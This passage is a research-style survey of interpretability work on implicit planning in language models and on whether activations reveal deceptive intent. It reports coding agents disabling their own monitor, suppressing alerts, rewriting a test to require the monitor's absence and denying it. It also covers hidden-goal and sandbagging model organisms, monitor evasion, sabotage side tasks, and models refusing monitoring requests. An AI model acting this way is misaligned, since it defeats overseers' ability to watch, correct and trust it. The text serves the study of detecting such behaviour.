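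They repeated the injection on 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. Those lines often didn't rhyme. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

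This is strong evidence that the model can write towards a word it has represented in advance, but it's less clear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either the transcoder missed some features or the model doesn't always plan. They also report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from those successes.

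### Swapping activations between two poems

*Activation patching* doesn't require a transcoder. Ma and Rui used pairs of prompts that differ in one word. One prompt reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright, / and hoped that", and the other has "fear" in place of "fright". The procedure is:

1. Run the model on the "fear" prompt and save the activation at one token and layer.
2. Run it on the "fright" prompt, and replace the activation at the same token and layer with the saved one.
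3. Let the model finish the line, and record which word it rhymes with.

Patching the activation at the rhyme word itself produced, in one case, "and hoped that someone would appear". The prompt still contained "fright", so the new rhyme must have come from the patched activation.

Before patching, linear probes were trained on 1,000 couplets and tested on 200. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequencies. Probes did far better on couplets, especially at the rhyme word and the line break. In the Gemma-3 family, probes did better at the line break than at the first word of the second line, by 11 percentage points in the 1-billion-parameter model and 38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, only the larger models showed a clear advantage at the line break.

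They then patched five pairs of prompts, with 20 completions for each. This table shows how often the line ended with the new rhyme when they replaced the activations at every layer of one token:

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the ten other models tested, patching the line break produced the new rhyme at most 7 percent of the time. Some of these matches are probably coincidence, since the smallest Qwen model reached 7 percent when patched at the line break but only 1 percent when patched at the rhyme word.

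A mutual information estimate at the line break could be high in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because a probe can predict the rhyme there. But these models evidently get the rhyme by attending back to the rhyme word. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes an attention head in Llama 3.2 that could do this. In a simpler rhyming task, just before the answer, the head attends to the word to be rhymed and seems to copy its sound.

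In Gemma-3-27B, by contrast, patching the rhyme word works in the early layers and stops working around layer 30, just as patching the line break starts to work. The effect at the line break peaks at 63 percent in layer 33. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. They ran the original prompt with only the rhyme word's activation replaced and saved the five heads' outputs at the line break. Inserting only those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run produced the new rhyme 57 percent of the time, or 90 percent of the effect of replacing the line break's whole activation at the best layer. Randomly chosen heads had no effect. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only five pairs of prompts, and the effect at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 percent across them.

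### Do the words before the rhyme change?

The prompts in this experiment already include the start of the second line, and the score depends only on how the line ends. The experiment therefore locates the information about the rhyme, but doesn't test whether the model chooses the earlier words in the line to lead up to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen also require this for planning.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test has 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 105 call for "an", as in "an accountant". The two smallest Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in over 80 percent of the cases that needed it. They then changed the features for the planned word. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly chosen it. Multiplying them by five made the models much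 more likely to write "an" where they had wrongly chosen "a". Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change had much effect in the cases that called for "a", which is the usual choice.

Most of the "accountant" feature's influence on the score of "an" must pass through later features, including ones that promote the article. With all the other features frozen, so that the "accountant" feature could only act directly, the same changes had a much weaker effect.

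The smaller models failed even though they had the answer. In a subtraction task, they worked out that one dog was left but wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 percent for the 14-billion-parameter model. But the steered wording didn't make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original wording did. Their analysis of the network suggests that this is because, near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme. This matches the patching results for Qwen.

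Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, came to a very different conclusion, that implicit planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters, by steering with average activations. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, they calculated

$$v = \bar h_{\text{-ight}} - \bar h_{\text{-ing}}$$

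where each $\bar h$ is the average activation over 85 first lines with that rhyme, at one layer and one token. They then added $1.5\,v$ to the activation at that layer and token while the model read a new line. For a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma-2 9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, the second line became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

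One experiment tested whether the middle of a line leads up to its rhyme. The model was given only the second line of a poem, without its last word, and had to fill in that word. Given "Soaring above bathed in a golden", for example, a model can easily fill in "light" without knowing that the line came from a poem. For all 23 models, the filled-in word had the original rhyme more often than chance. For lines steered toward a new rhyme, it had the new rhyme about as often as it had the original rhyme for unsteered lines.

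They also steered answers to questions. When they pushed the models from "eye" towards "heart", every model wrote "an" less often and "a" more often before reaching the noun.

### Why the planning studies disagree

Most of the rhyme results in Maar and colleagues come from steering at the rhyme word, and a model could respond to this steering without planning. If it uses the activation at "wing" only when it produces the rhyme, then making that activation resemble the one for "light" is much like editing the prompt. Steering at the line break is a stricter test, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma-2 9B and Gemma-3 27B. This agrees with the results of Ma and Rui, who didn't test Gemma-2. Size alone can't explain the handover, since Gemma-2 9B is smaller than Gemma-3 12B and much smaller than Llama-3.1-70B.

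The changed wording before the rhyme is better evidence of planning, but the two groups measured it differently. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so any clue to the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and left the steering on while the model chose the last word. The model therefore already had strong information about the rhyme, and a little extra help from the wording would have been hard to detect. Hanna and Ameisen also changed only the features that a rule of thumb identified as rhyme features, and this rule missed some.

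However, with the first line removed, the test may not separate the effect of sound from the effect of subject. Lines that end in "night" and "light" differ in meaning from lines that end in "king" and "ring", so the steering vector probably contains information about both sound and subject. It might make the model write about golden skies, after which "light" is a natural last word even if the model hadn't planned it. The experiment's chance level is based on how often other rhymes turn up, so it doesn't rule this out. A fairer comparison would steer towards the same subjects using words with a different sound.

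Much of the disagreement about "a" and "an" comes from what each group counted as planning. Hanna and Ameisen emphasised whether a model reliably chose the right article, while Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in how often it chose each one. Maar and colleagues also kept only questions that small models could answer, and included one example with "a" and one with "an" in each prompt. A weak influence on the choice of article at 1 billion parameters is compatible with models choosing reliably only at 14 billion. Hanna and Ameisen themselves found planning features in models that did the task badly.

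Claude's features represented particular words, but the Gemma models may plan a sound more firmly than a particular word. When Maar and colleagues tried to steer between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they shifted the probabilities by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma-2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3 27B.

One of the paper's smaller experiments distinguishes planning from improvisation particularly well. The question is "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer begins "Now there". When steered towards the answer 1, Gemma-3 27B wrote "is" in 93 percent of runs and gave "1" as the number in 58 percent. The number might have changed only because it had to agree with the verb. But when "is" was typed into the prompt without steering, the model never continued with "1", so steering must have changed more than the verb on this prompt. The effect was much weaker on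 average, with about 9 percent of answers moving from 3 to 1.

### Decoding without intervention

Other studies use the word "planning" for successful prediction alone. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, trained small neural networks to predict six properties of a response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The properties were:

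- the length of the response
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal appears in a story
- which option the model picks after explaining itself
- whether its answer is correct
- whether its verdict on a statement matches the facts

All six were predictable to some extent. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.85 for length and 0.82 for reasoning steps. On prompts from a different dataset, the correlations fell to 0.64 and 0.66. Dong and colleagues conclude that models plan parts of their response in advance, but they leave open whether the model uses these representations as it writes.

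If a model doesn't use the future information in its activations, the probes have found only that the prompt predicts the response. A broad question about the oceans calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a hard mathematics problem takes more steps than an easy one. The activations could reflect this breadth or difficulty without containing a target length. A probe's length predictions would still be useful, for allocating computing time, for example, but changing the activations to make the probe predict a different length wouldn't change the length of the response.

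Hanna and Ameisen ran the causal test for the animal in the story. In Llama-3 8B, their probe predicted the animal nearly as well as the original study had, with a score between 0.6 and 0.7 out of 1. They then copied the last token's activations, in every layer, from a prompt that had led to a different animal into the run on the original prompt. The story switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10 percent of cases, and in most cases the animal stayed the same. The signal at the last token evidently has little effect on the choice. But the rest of the original prompt was still available, so the model could have held the same information at earlier tokens.

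Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on the tasks. They trained a small network to predict, at each token of the reasoning, the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning and the final answer.

In one task, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The probe's probability for the correct answer stayed near 0.5 until the model had counted the last digit, then jumped to 0.94 in Qwen3-32B and 0.97 in the smaller model. The prompt determines the answer from the start, so the early activations contain it in Shannon's sense, but the model had not yet computed it in a form the probe could use.

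On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of reasoning. But in almost every task, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore think the early predictions reflect a rough impression rather than a plan.

They also show how a probe's success at predicting length can mislead. In the digit-counting task, the probe predicted the length of the reasoning well, but a longer list takes longer to count, so it could have relied on the list's length. In a task about following connections between points, the length of the list doesn't reveal how long the path is, and the probe predicted poorly. A similar shortcut may explain some of the length correlations that Dong and colleagues found.

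If the model doesn't use the early information that predicts its answer, then the written reasoning produces the answer, and the probe has only found that some questions have predictable answers. If the model does use it, the reasoning may justify a choice the model has already made. Predicting the answer can't distinguish these cases, but patching in early activations from a question with a different answer could help. The early prediction is useful in either case. Xu and colleagues had the model skip its reasoning when the prediction was confident. Qwen3-32B did so on 16.2 percent of the common-sense questions, and its average accuracy across tasks fell by only 0.03 points.

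### When an intervention misleads

Interventions can give false positives because they may put the model in a state it would never reach normally. For example, ordinary text never produces a line break whose activation represents "fear" when the word just before it is "fright". Steering often moves the model even further from its normal states. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied rhyme features by seven in their couplet experiment. In a test on antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues had to raise a feature to about four times its normal strength to change the model's answer.

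Suppose a later layer responds to a planning signal only when its strength exceeds 3, and in normal use the strength is always between 0 and 1. Multiplying a signal of strength 1 by 5 would then change the output, even though the model never normally uses the signal. Ma and Rui acknowledge that, similarly, the rhyme information at the line break in Gemma-3-27B might influence the output only when patching inserts it.

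Two controls rule out some simpler explanations. Replacing the activation at the rhyme word with zeros, or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather, almost never produced the new rhyme. The effect therefore depends on which rhyme the patch contains, not just on disrupting the model. But these controls don't show that the model uses the same mechanism when its activations are left unchanged.

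Removing information avoids an artificially strong signal, but it can produce false negatives if the model can get the same information elsewhere. Gemma-3 27B still rhymed well when Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens from attending to either the line break or the rhyme word alone, but it mostly failed when they blocked both. Blocking only the line break might therefore have led someone to conclude that the model didn't use it. The model's attention heads have a similar redundancy. Ma and Rui found no measurable effect from patching any single head at the line break, and almost none from patching the top three together, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46 percent of the time.

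A backup could also affect the near-zero results for Qwen and Llama. When Ma and Rui patched the line break, the model could still read the original rhyme word. However, patching the rhyme word worked in these models even in late layers, when the model could already have copied the original rhyme to the line break. So when the two tokens carry different rhymes, Qwen and Llama follow the rhyme word. They might still use the line break if the rhyme word were unavailable. Researchers could test this by blocking attention to the rhyme word after the model has copied the rhyme to the line break, and checking whether the model can still complete the couplet.

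## Can activations reveal intent?

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had weakened the system that monitors them for misbehaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence in finishing the job, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

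*OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes two cases. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to gather employee feedback from a workplace chat channel without posting anything there. When the monitor stalled, the agent initially decided that this rule did not cover automatic safety alerts, then reversed itself and ordered a second agent to suppress them. The first agent told the researcher only that no messages had gone out. In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a program from a reference version. Although another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor, it removed the monitor and replaced the test that guaranteed monitoring with one that required the monitor to be absent. When the user asked, it denied removing the monitor.

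OpenAI wants to know whether the agents failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a specific tendency to evade it. It plans to build paired evaluations, rerun the agents from the same point, and probe their activations. The strongest evidence so far that activations can help with such questions comes from supervised probes, which learn from examples researchers have labelled honest or deceptive. No study seems to have directly estimated the mutual information between a language model's activations and its intent.

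### What would count as the right answer?

Researchers who probe for a planned rhyme can check the prediction against the end of the line. An agent's output doesn't show in the same way why it removed a monitor, because the reason depends partly on what the agent would have done in other situations. Suppose researchers repeated the copying task with a reference version that lacked a harmless logging tool instead of the monitor. If the agent removed the tool just as readily, over-persistence would be the better explanation. If it removed monitors more readily than other components, that would suggest evasion. The activations from one run might contain the cause of the agent's choice, but researchers could not label them without knowing how the agent behaves across such cases.

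Ward and colleagues' definition of intent leads to a similar test. Roughly, the agent intended to get rid of the monitor only if it would have acted differently if the monitor was going to disappear anyway. But the definition assumes a system that uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way, and they say it is unclear how closely language models fit that description.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the labelled examples needed to test whether a deception detector works. The detector is meant to find *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play causes a false belief, but it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical,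 it is probably following a habit.

Smith and colleagues describe a language model with the same ambiguity. Its training rewarded it for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. They would guess it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to tell.

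The prompts that researchers use to make models lie have two other problems. A model that plays a dishonest character may only be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, in which case its false statement is sincere.

Many researchers therefore set motive aside and look for lies, meaning statements that the model believes to be false. But as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out, people can also deceive through actions or omissions, without saying anything false. The first OpenAI agent's report that no messages had gone out omitted the suppressed alerts but was apparently true, so a lie detector should not have flagged it. The second agent's denial was false, and a lie detector might help show whether the agent knew that, but not why the agent removed the monitor.

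Other work relies on behaviour alone. *DECOR* (2026) sets aside "unobservable intent" and audits text for observable distortions of information. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) infers a hidden goal when a model's answers lean consistently in one direction, but acknowledges that a high score could reflect either a deliberate lie or a systematic hallucination.

### Broken promises in a game

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) comes close to a direct mutual information estimate of intent, but it uses text rather than activations. Copies of Gemma-3 12B played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players also sent each other a message in each round. The prompt gave each player a neutral, benevolent or deceptive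 persona, and one move in ten was reversed at random.

The researchers measured how much information a player's message shared with its next move, given the moves just made. They found 0.50 bits for benevolent players, 0.49 for neutral ones and 0.02 for deceptive ones. Mutual information doesn't measure honesty, though the researchers interpret a value near zero as a sign of lying. If a player always announced the opposite of its next move, its messages would share as much information with its moves as a perfectly honest player's would. They would share none if the player always promised to cooperate, whether or not it kept its word.

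They then trained linear probes on activations from 1,261 rounds in which a deceptive player had promised to cooperate. In 25 of these rounds, the player chose to cooperate and chance reversed its move. In the rest, it chose to defect, which they count as deceptive intent. A detector that labelled every round as deceptive would be right 98 percent of the time, so they report the *AUC* (area under the ROC curve) instead of the accuracy. The AUC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive round higher than a randomly chosen reversed one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

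The activation probe had an AUC of 1.00. A classifier that used facts from the prompt, such as the persona and the players' earlier moves, reached 0.76, and one that used the text of the message reached 0.65.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the probe reads the activation at the token where the player declares its choice, and that choice is also the label. The player declares it at the end of its turn by writing "ACTION:" and then "Cooperate" or "Defect". Someone who read this output, before chance reversed any moves, would have scored 1.00 without looking at any activations. To test whether the player had planned to break its promise, researchers would need activations from an earlier point, such as when it was writing the promise.

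Having only 25 reversed rounds also limits the precision of the result. Even if the probe got all 25 right and the rounds were independent, its true error rate on such rounds could plausibly be as high as 11 percent.

### Lies learned in training

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors on two kinds of lying. For the first, they used prompts to make models give wrong answers to trivia questions that the models could answer correctly. For the second, they trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it when asked. For example, one type of model assumed that the user was female, and another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English.

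Cooney and colleagues had to show that these models were lying and not just repeating a trained denial. They kept training examples only if the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief, then checked whether the belief affected other tasks. If a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", a model that believes the user is female should choose *allée*, the feminine form. On tests like this, the models built on Qwen 3.6 27B used the gender they had learned in 78 percent of cases. They also surveyed seven earlier families of test models and found limited evidence that those models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

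This table gives the median *balanced accuracy* of three detectors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Yes-or-no probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

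The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning as well as the answer, scored 0.82 on trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

On trained lies, the first probe had an AUC of 0.75, but its balanced accuracy was close to chance. Lies still tended to score higher than honest answers, so the alarm threshold was probably wrong for these models. The researchers had set it so that 1 percent of ordinary answers would trigger an alarm. An overseer faces the same difficulty, because they must choose a threshold before knowing which answers are lies.

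Small errors in setting thresholds can also change a headline result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with 1 percent false alarms. Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2 percent.

Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors were better at detecting lies that models were prompted to tell when the models were more capable, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71. Cooney and colleagues don't know whether this trend holds for lies that models are trained to tell. They conclude that current detectors could contribute to a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes, such as the claim that it doesn't believe it has a particular goal. Training a model against a monitor can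 also weaken the signals that detectors rely on.

### Probes for sabotage

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got much better results with more training data and larger probes. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model believes is false. In most transcripts, an assistant answers a question and then makes a true or false claim about its answer, such as that it was accurate. The transcript usually contains the evidence needed to label the claim. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly do not try to detect deceptive intent.

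The researchers tested the probes on agents doing computer tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments. In half of the 700 runs for each agent, the instructions included a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". They counted steps as sabotage from the point where the agent began the side task.

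The best AUC was 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. In a second set of environments, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gaps were often larger when the researchers set each threshold to flag 1 percent of innocent steps. In SHADE-Arena, the best probe then caught 73.0 percent of the sabotage steps by Qwen3.5-397B, while the same model caught 30.2 percent when it monitored its own transcripts. For Nemotron-3 Ultra, the figures were 45.6 and 22.4 percent. On a third agent, Kimi K3, the best probe caught 64.5 percent, but GPT-6.1 Sol caught 65.1 percent by reading only the transcript. Two Claude models refused too many monitoring requests to be compared at this threshold.

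Even with a false-positive rate of 1 percent, most alarms can be false. Suppose one step in a thousand is sabotage. In 100,000 steps, the Qwen probe would catch 73 of the 100 sabotage steps and flag about 1,000 innocent ones, so only about one alarm in 15 would be real. If false alarms were independent, a 50-step session without sabotage would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one. The false-positive rate could also be higher in new environments, because the researchers set the thresholds on the same scenarios they tested on.

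Some of the probes' advantage may come from the agent's system prompt, which the text monitors could not see. The agent's activations depend on everything it has read, presumably including the instruction to carry out the side task. Detecting that instruction can't fully explain the advantage, because a probe that did only this would also flag the steps before the side task began, which count as innocent. But all the sabotage in these tests followed an instruction, so the results don't show that a probe would detect a goal the model had acquired in some other way.

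### Goals that are inactive when measured

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested models trained to have a hidden goal. They used seven types of model from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, and asked each model whether it had a particular goal. Some models lied by denying a goal they had, but the same denial could be honest from a model without that goal, so the text alone can't show which denials are lies.

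The AUC was above 0.90 for five of the eight models. This is higher than the 0.75 that Cooney and colleagues reported for their activation probes, although differences in the test transcripts could explain part of the gap. The researchers also asked each model "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This simpler method did about as well as the largest probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908.

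The probe did worst on the model that deliberately fails at maths, with an AUC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the label may be wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked. When the conversation included an example of the model's hidden behaviour, the AUC rose to 0.93. But Cooney and colleagues had found that on 94 percent of new maths questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming. Both findings could be right if the belief is active while the model does maths and inactive while it talks about itself. Even so, researchers now have to use detectors to judge the labels they need for testing detectors, which is awkward.

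The eighth model shows this problem more clearly. When the system prompt said the user was a business customer, the model steered questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs, and denied having this goal. When the prompt said the user was on the free tier, it behaved like the original model. The probe caught 94 percent of the false denials to business customers, with 2 percent false alarms. On the free tier it caught 2 percent of the denials, no more than its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona might be said to "believe" that it has no hidden goal. An auditor who tested only the free tier would find nothing, although the same network promotes Bird Labs to business customers.

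### Deceptive output without a deceptive mechanism

Even when a model has clearly said something false and misleading, researchers can misidentify the cause. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it trades on inside information, and the other determines whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time, the system trades illegally and denies it. An observer could call that deceit, but the denial results from a coin toss, and its effect on the user plays no part in producing it.

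In another example, a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". Suppose the software always picks the most likely token until the user asks for the number, and then samples the answer at random. The model may answer 3 in one run and 7 in another, although its activations were identical until the answer. No probe of the earlier activations could have found the 7, because the model had not yet settled on it. Shkolnikov uses the term *deferred commitment* for the mistake of treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it.

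For the same reason, it is useful for OpenAI to rerun its agents from the same point. If an agent removes the monitor in nine out of ten continuations, its state at that point already made removal likely. If it does so in one out of a hundred, random token selection played a large part.

To test whether a model lies for advantage, Shkolnikov compares its denial of an illegal trade it made, which may benefit it, with its confession to a trade it never made, which would not. If the model favours both falsehoods equally, it is unreliable but not strategic. Shkolnikov's experiments on two families of models found deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism. Other interventions showed that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for a misleading answer. This causal effect is better evidence of strategy than a high probe score.

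Shkolnikov adds that the goal might still have come from the prompt or the training data rather than the model itself. Where a goal came from probably matters less to an overseer than whether the model will pursue it in other situations.

Most probe studies don't include such causal tests. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) could still decode whether a customer was entitled to something just before Qwen3.5-27B gave a deceptive answer about it. The paper cautions that this does not establish that the signal represents a belief or causes the deception. Intervening on the signal may also be difficult. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions in activations that distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones, depending on the model. If researchers removed one direction and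 the deception continued, the model might be using another.

### One prompt in a thousand

Suppose researchers solved the labelling problem and could record whether a harmful intent was active in each run. If it were active in one run in a thousand, even a perfect signal would have only 0.0114 bits of mutual information with this label, the same limit as for an equally rare harmful action. The signal would provide almost 10 bits in the run where the intent was active, but mutual information averages this with the 0.0014 bits it would provide in each of the other 999.

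With 10,000 runs, sampling bias alone gives 256 unrelated codes an estimate of about 0.005 bits. (The bias formula would give 0.018 bits, more than the label's entire entropy, because ten harmful runs are too few for it to work.)

That is enough to hide a very good detector. At this frequency, a detector that catches 73 percent of cases with a 1 percent false alarm rate shares only 0.0040 bits with the label, so a researcher who ranked signals by estimated mutual information could place it below 256 codes unrelated to the intent.

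The same 10,000 runs would be enough to show that the alarm works. It would go off in about seven of the ten harmful runs and about 100 of the 9,990 others, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. Because the alarm has only two values, its sampling bias is less than 0.0001 bits. The codes do so badly because they spread ten cases over 256 categories that the compression formed for other purposes. A supervised probe tests for one distinction that the researchers fixed in advance, so evaluating it takes far fewer harmful runs.

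Researchers could raise the label's entropy to 1 bit by making half of their sample harmful, much as FIBS balances true and false statements, but only if they can already recognise harmful runs or produce them on demand. If they sample 1,000 prompts at random instead, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them activates the intent. If the intent depends on a condition that the tests never create, like the business customers in the Bird Labs example, no number of runs will be enough.

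## What validation would make such a measurement trustworthy?

Researchers have to test a detector where they already know the answer, because they can't check it against hidden goals that nobody has found. They can start with artificial data and end with models deliberately trained to keep a secret. In between, they need to find out whether the result is stable, whether it beats a simple baseline, and whether the model uses the information the detector finds. The tests that take the least work should come first, because there is little point in planting goals in dozens of models to evaluate a score that changes whenever the codebook changes.

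### Artificial data with a known answer

The artificial test in which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues assigned 1,024 labels to real activations was the easiest of three simulations. In each one, the labels of a prefix and a last-layer activation match with a chosen probability, and they share 10 bits when they always match. The harder versions attach several different activations to each label:

| Simulation | What stands for each label |
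|---|---|
| Easiest | One prefix and one last-layer activation |
| Harder | 16 versions of each, made by changing one token, with noise added while the VQ-VAEs train |
| Hardest | 16 versions of each, from unrelated random text |

In all three simulations and at every codebook size, the estimates rose and fell with the true mutual information. The normalised estimates also came closer to the truth as the codebooks grew. A pipeline with a serious fault, such as a codebook that gives every input the same code, would have failed these tests.

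However, almost any code would give the right order. Suppose the labels match in 90 percent of runs. We can lower this to 50 percent by replacing the later activation's code, in about 44 percent of the runs, with one from a randomly chosen run. By the data-processing inequality, processing the codes this way cannot increase their mutual information. Even codes from an arbitrary lookup table would therefore pass, provided they shared some information and the sampling error was small.

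Normalising can also hide how much information the codes lose. In the hardest simulation, prefixes with the same label have nothing in common, and the VQ-VAE never receives the labels, so it has no way to group them. The codes share information only because each label's 16 prefixes happen to fall under some codes more than others. With 64 equally common codes on each side and labels that always match, this comes to roughly

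$$\frac{1}{2\ln 2}\cdot\frac{1}{1024}\left(\frac{64-1}{16}\right)^2 \approx 0.011\ \text{bits}$$

out of the 10 bits that the labels share. Dividing by the largest value turns 0.011 into 1, so the normalised curve still looks healthy.

The simulations vary how often the labels match, but not how prominently the activations encode them. None contains a weak plan among strong nuisance variation. Because the researchers chose which activations to pair, the simulations also can't test any link to behaviour.

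A more demanding simulation would add a known yes-or-no signal to real activations and weaken it until the codes no longer captured it. This would establish the method's detection limit, which is the smallest signal it can find, measured as a share of the activations' variance. If a linear probe could still find signals far below that limit, a low mutual information estimate would be poor evidence that a plan was absent.

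### Does the result survive a different setup?

Researchers should next repeat the measurement with changes that ought not to matter. Shuffling the runs and splitting them into smaller samples will expose sampling error. Retraining the VQ-VAE from a different random start will show whether the result depends on one codebook. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report results from multiple random seeds, but they say they trained each VQ-VAE only once per task and type of activation, so the published spread may leave out the variation between codebooks. Each VQ-VAE takes only 10,000 to 25,000 training steps, so training several would be practical.

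They also show how codebook size affects the simulations, but not how it affects the planning results. If the prefix shared more information with the second node than with the first at 64 codes, but less at 128, the reversal on short paths would be an artifact of codebook size.

Agreement between estimators is useful only if they can fail in different ways. In the planning study, the two estimators that gave essentially identical values used the same codes. Their agreement makes a sampling error less likely, but both would miss a plan that the codebook had dropped. A probe on the uncompressed activations would be a more independent check.

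A stable result still has to beat the baselines of the prompt's own tokens and an untrained network.

### Changing what the code records

To find out whether the model uses the information in a code, researchers have to change that information and see what the model writes. They can't simply replace all the prefix activations with those from another prompt. Later tokens get information about the prompt almost entirely through these activations, so this would be much the same as changing the prompt.

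The VQ-VAE's decoder offers a narrower intervention. Suppose a prefix has code $k$, and the model usually continues differently after prefixes with code $k'$. If $D(e_k)$ is the set of activations that the decoder builds from codebook entry $e_k$, researchers could run the model with

$$H' = H + D(e_{k'}) - D(e_k)$$

This changes only the part of the activations that distinguishes the two codes. If the continuation becomes typical of $k'$, the model probably uses something that the code records. As a control, researchers should make random changes of the same size. If those alter the text just as often, the intervention has merely disrupted the model.

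An unchanged continuation is harder to interpret, because the model may not use the information or may recover it from the part of the activations that the intervention left alone. The reconstruction errors show that this part is large in the planning study. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues report no intervention of this kind, so their study supports claims about dependence but not about use.

### Models with a planted secret

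None of these tests involves a concealed goal. To test for one, researchers use *model organisms*, models they have deliberately given a known fault. A detector fails if it misses the fault or flags harmless models.

Researchers first have to check that the test model has the hidden behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set its criteria before testing 13 existing model organisms. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model did. Only seven passed, so a detector that found nothing in the other six might have been right.

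Planting the behaviour should also leave the model otherwise normal. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares what earlier studies measured. Several of those studies reported how often the behaviour appeared but did not check whether the activations still looked natural. Without that check, a method that reads activations could score well by recognising the side effects of the extra training.

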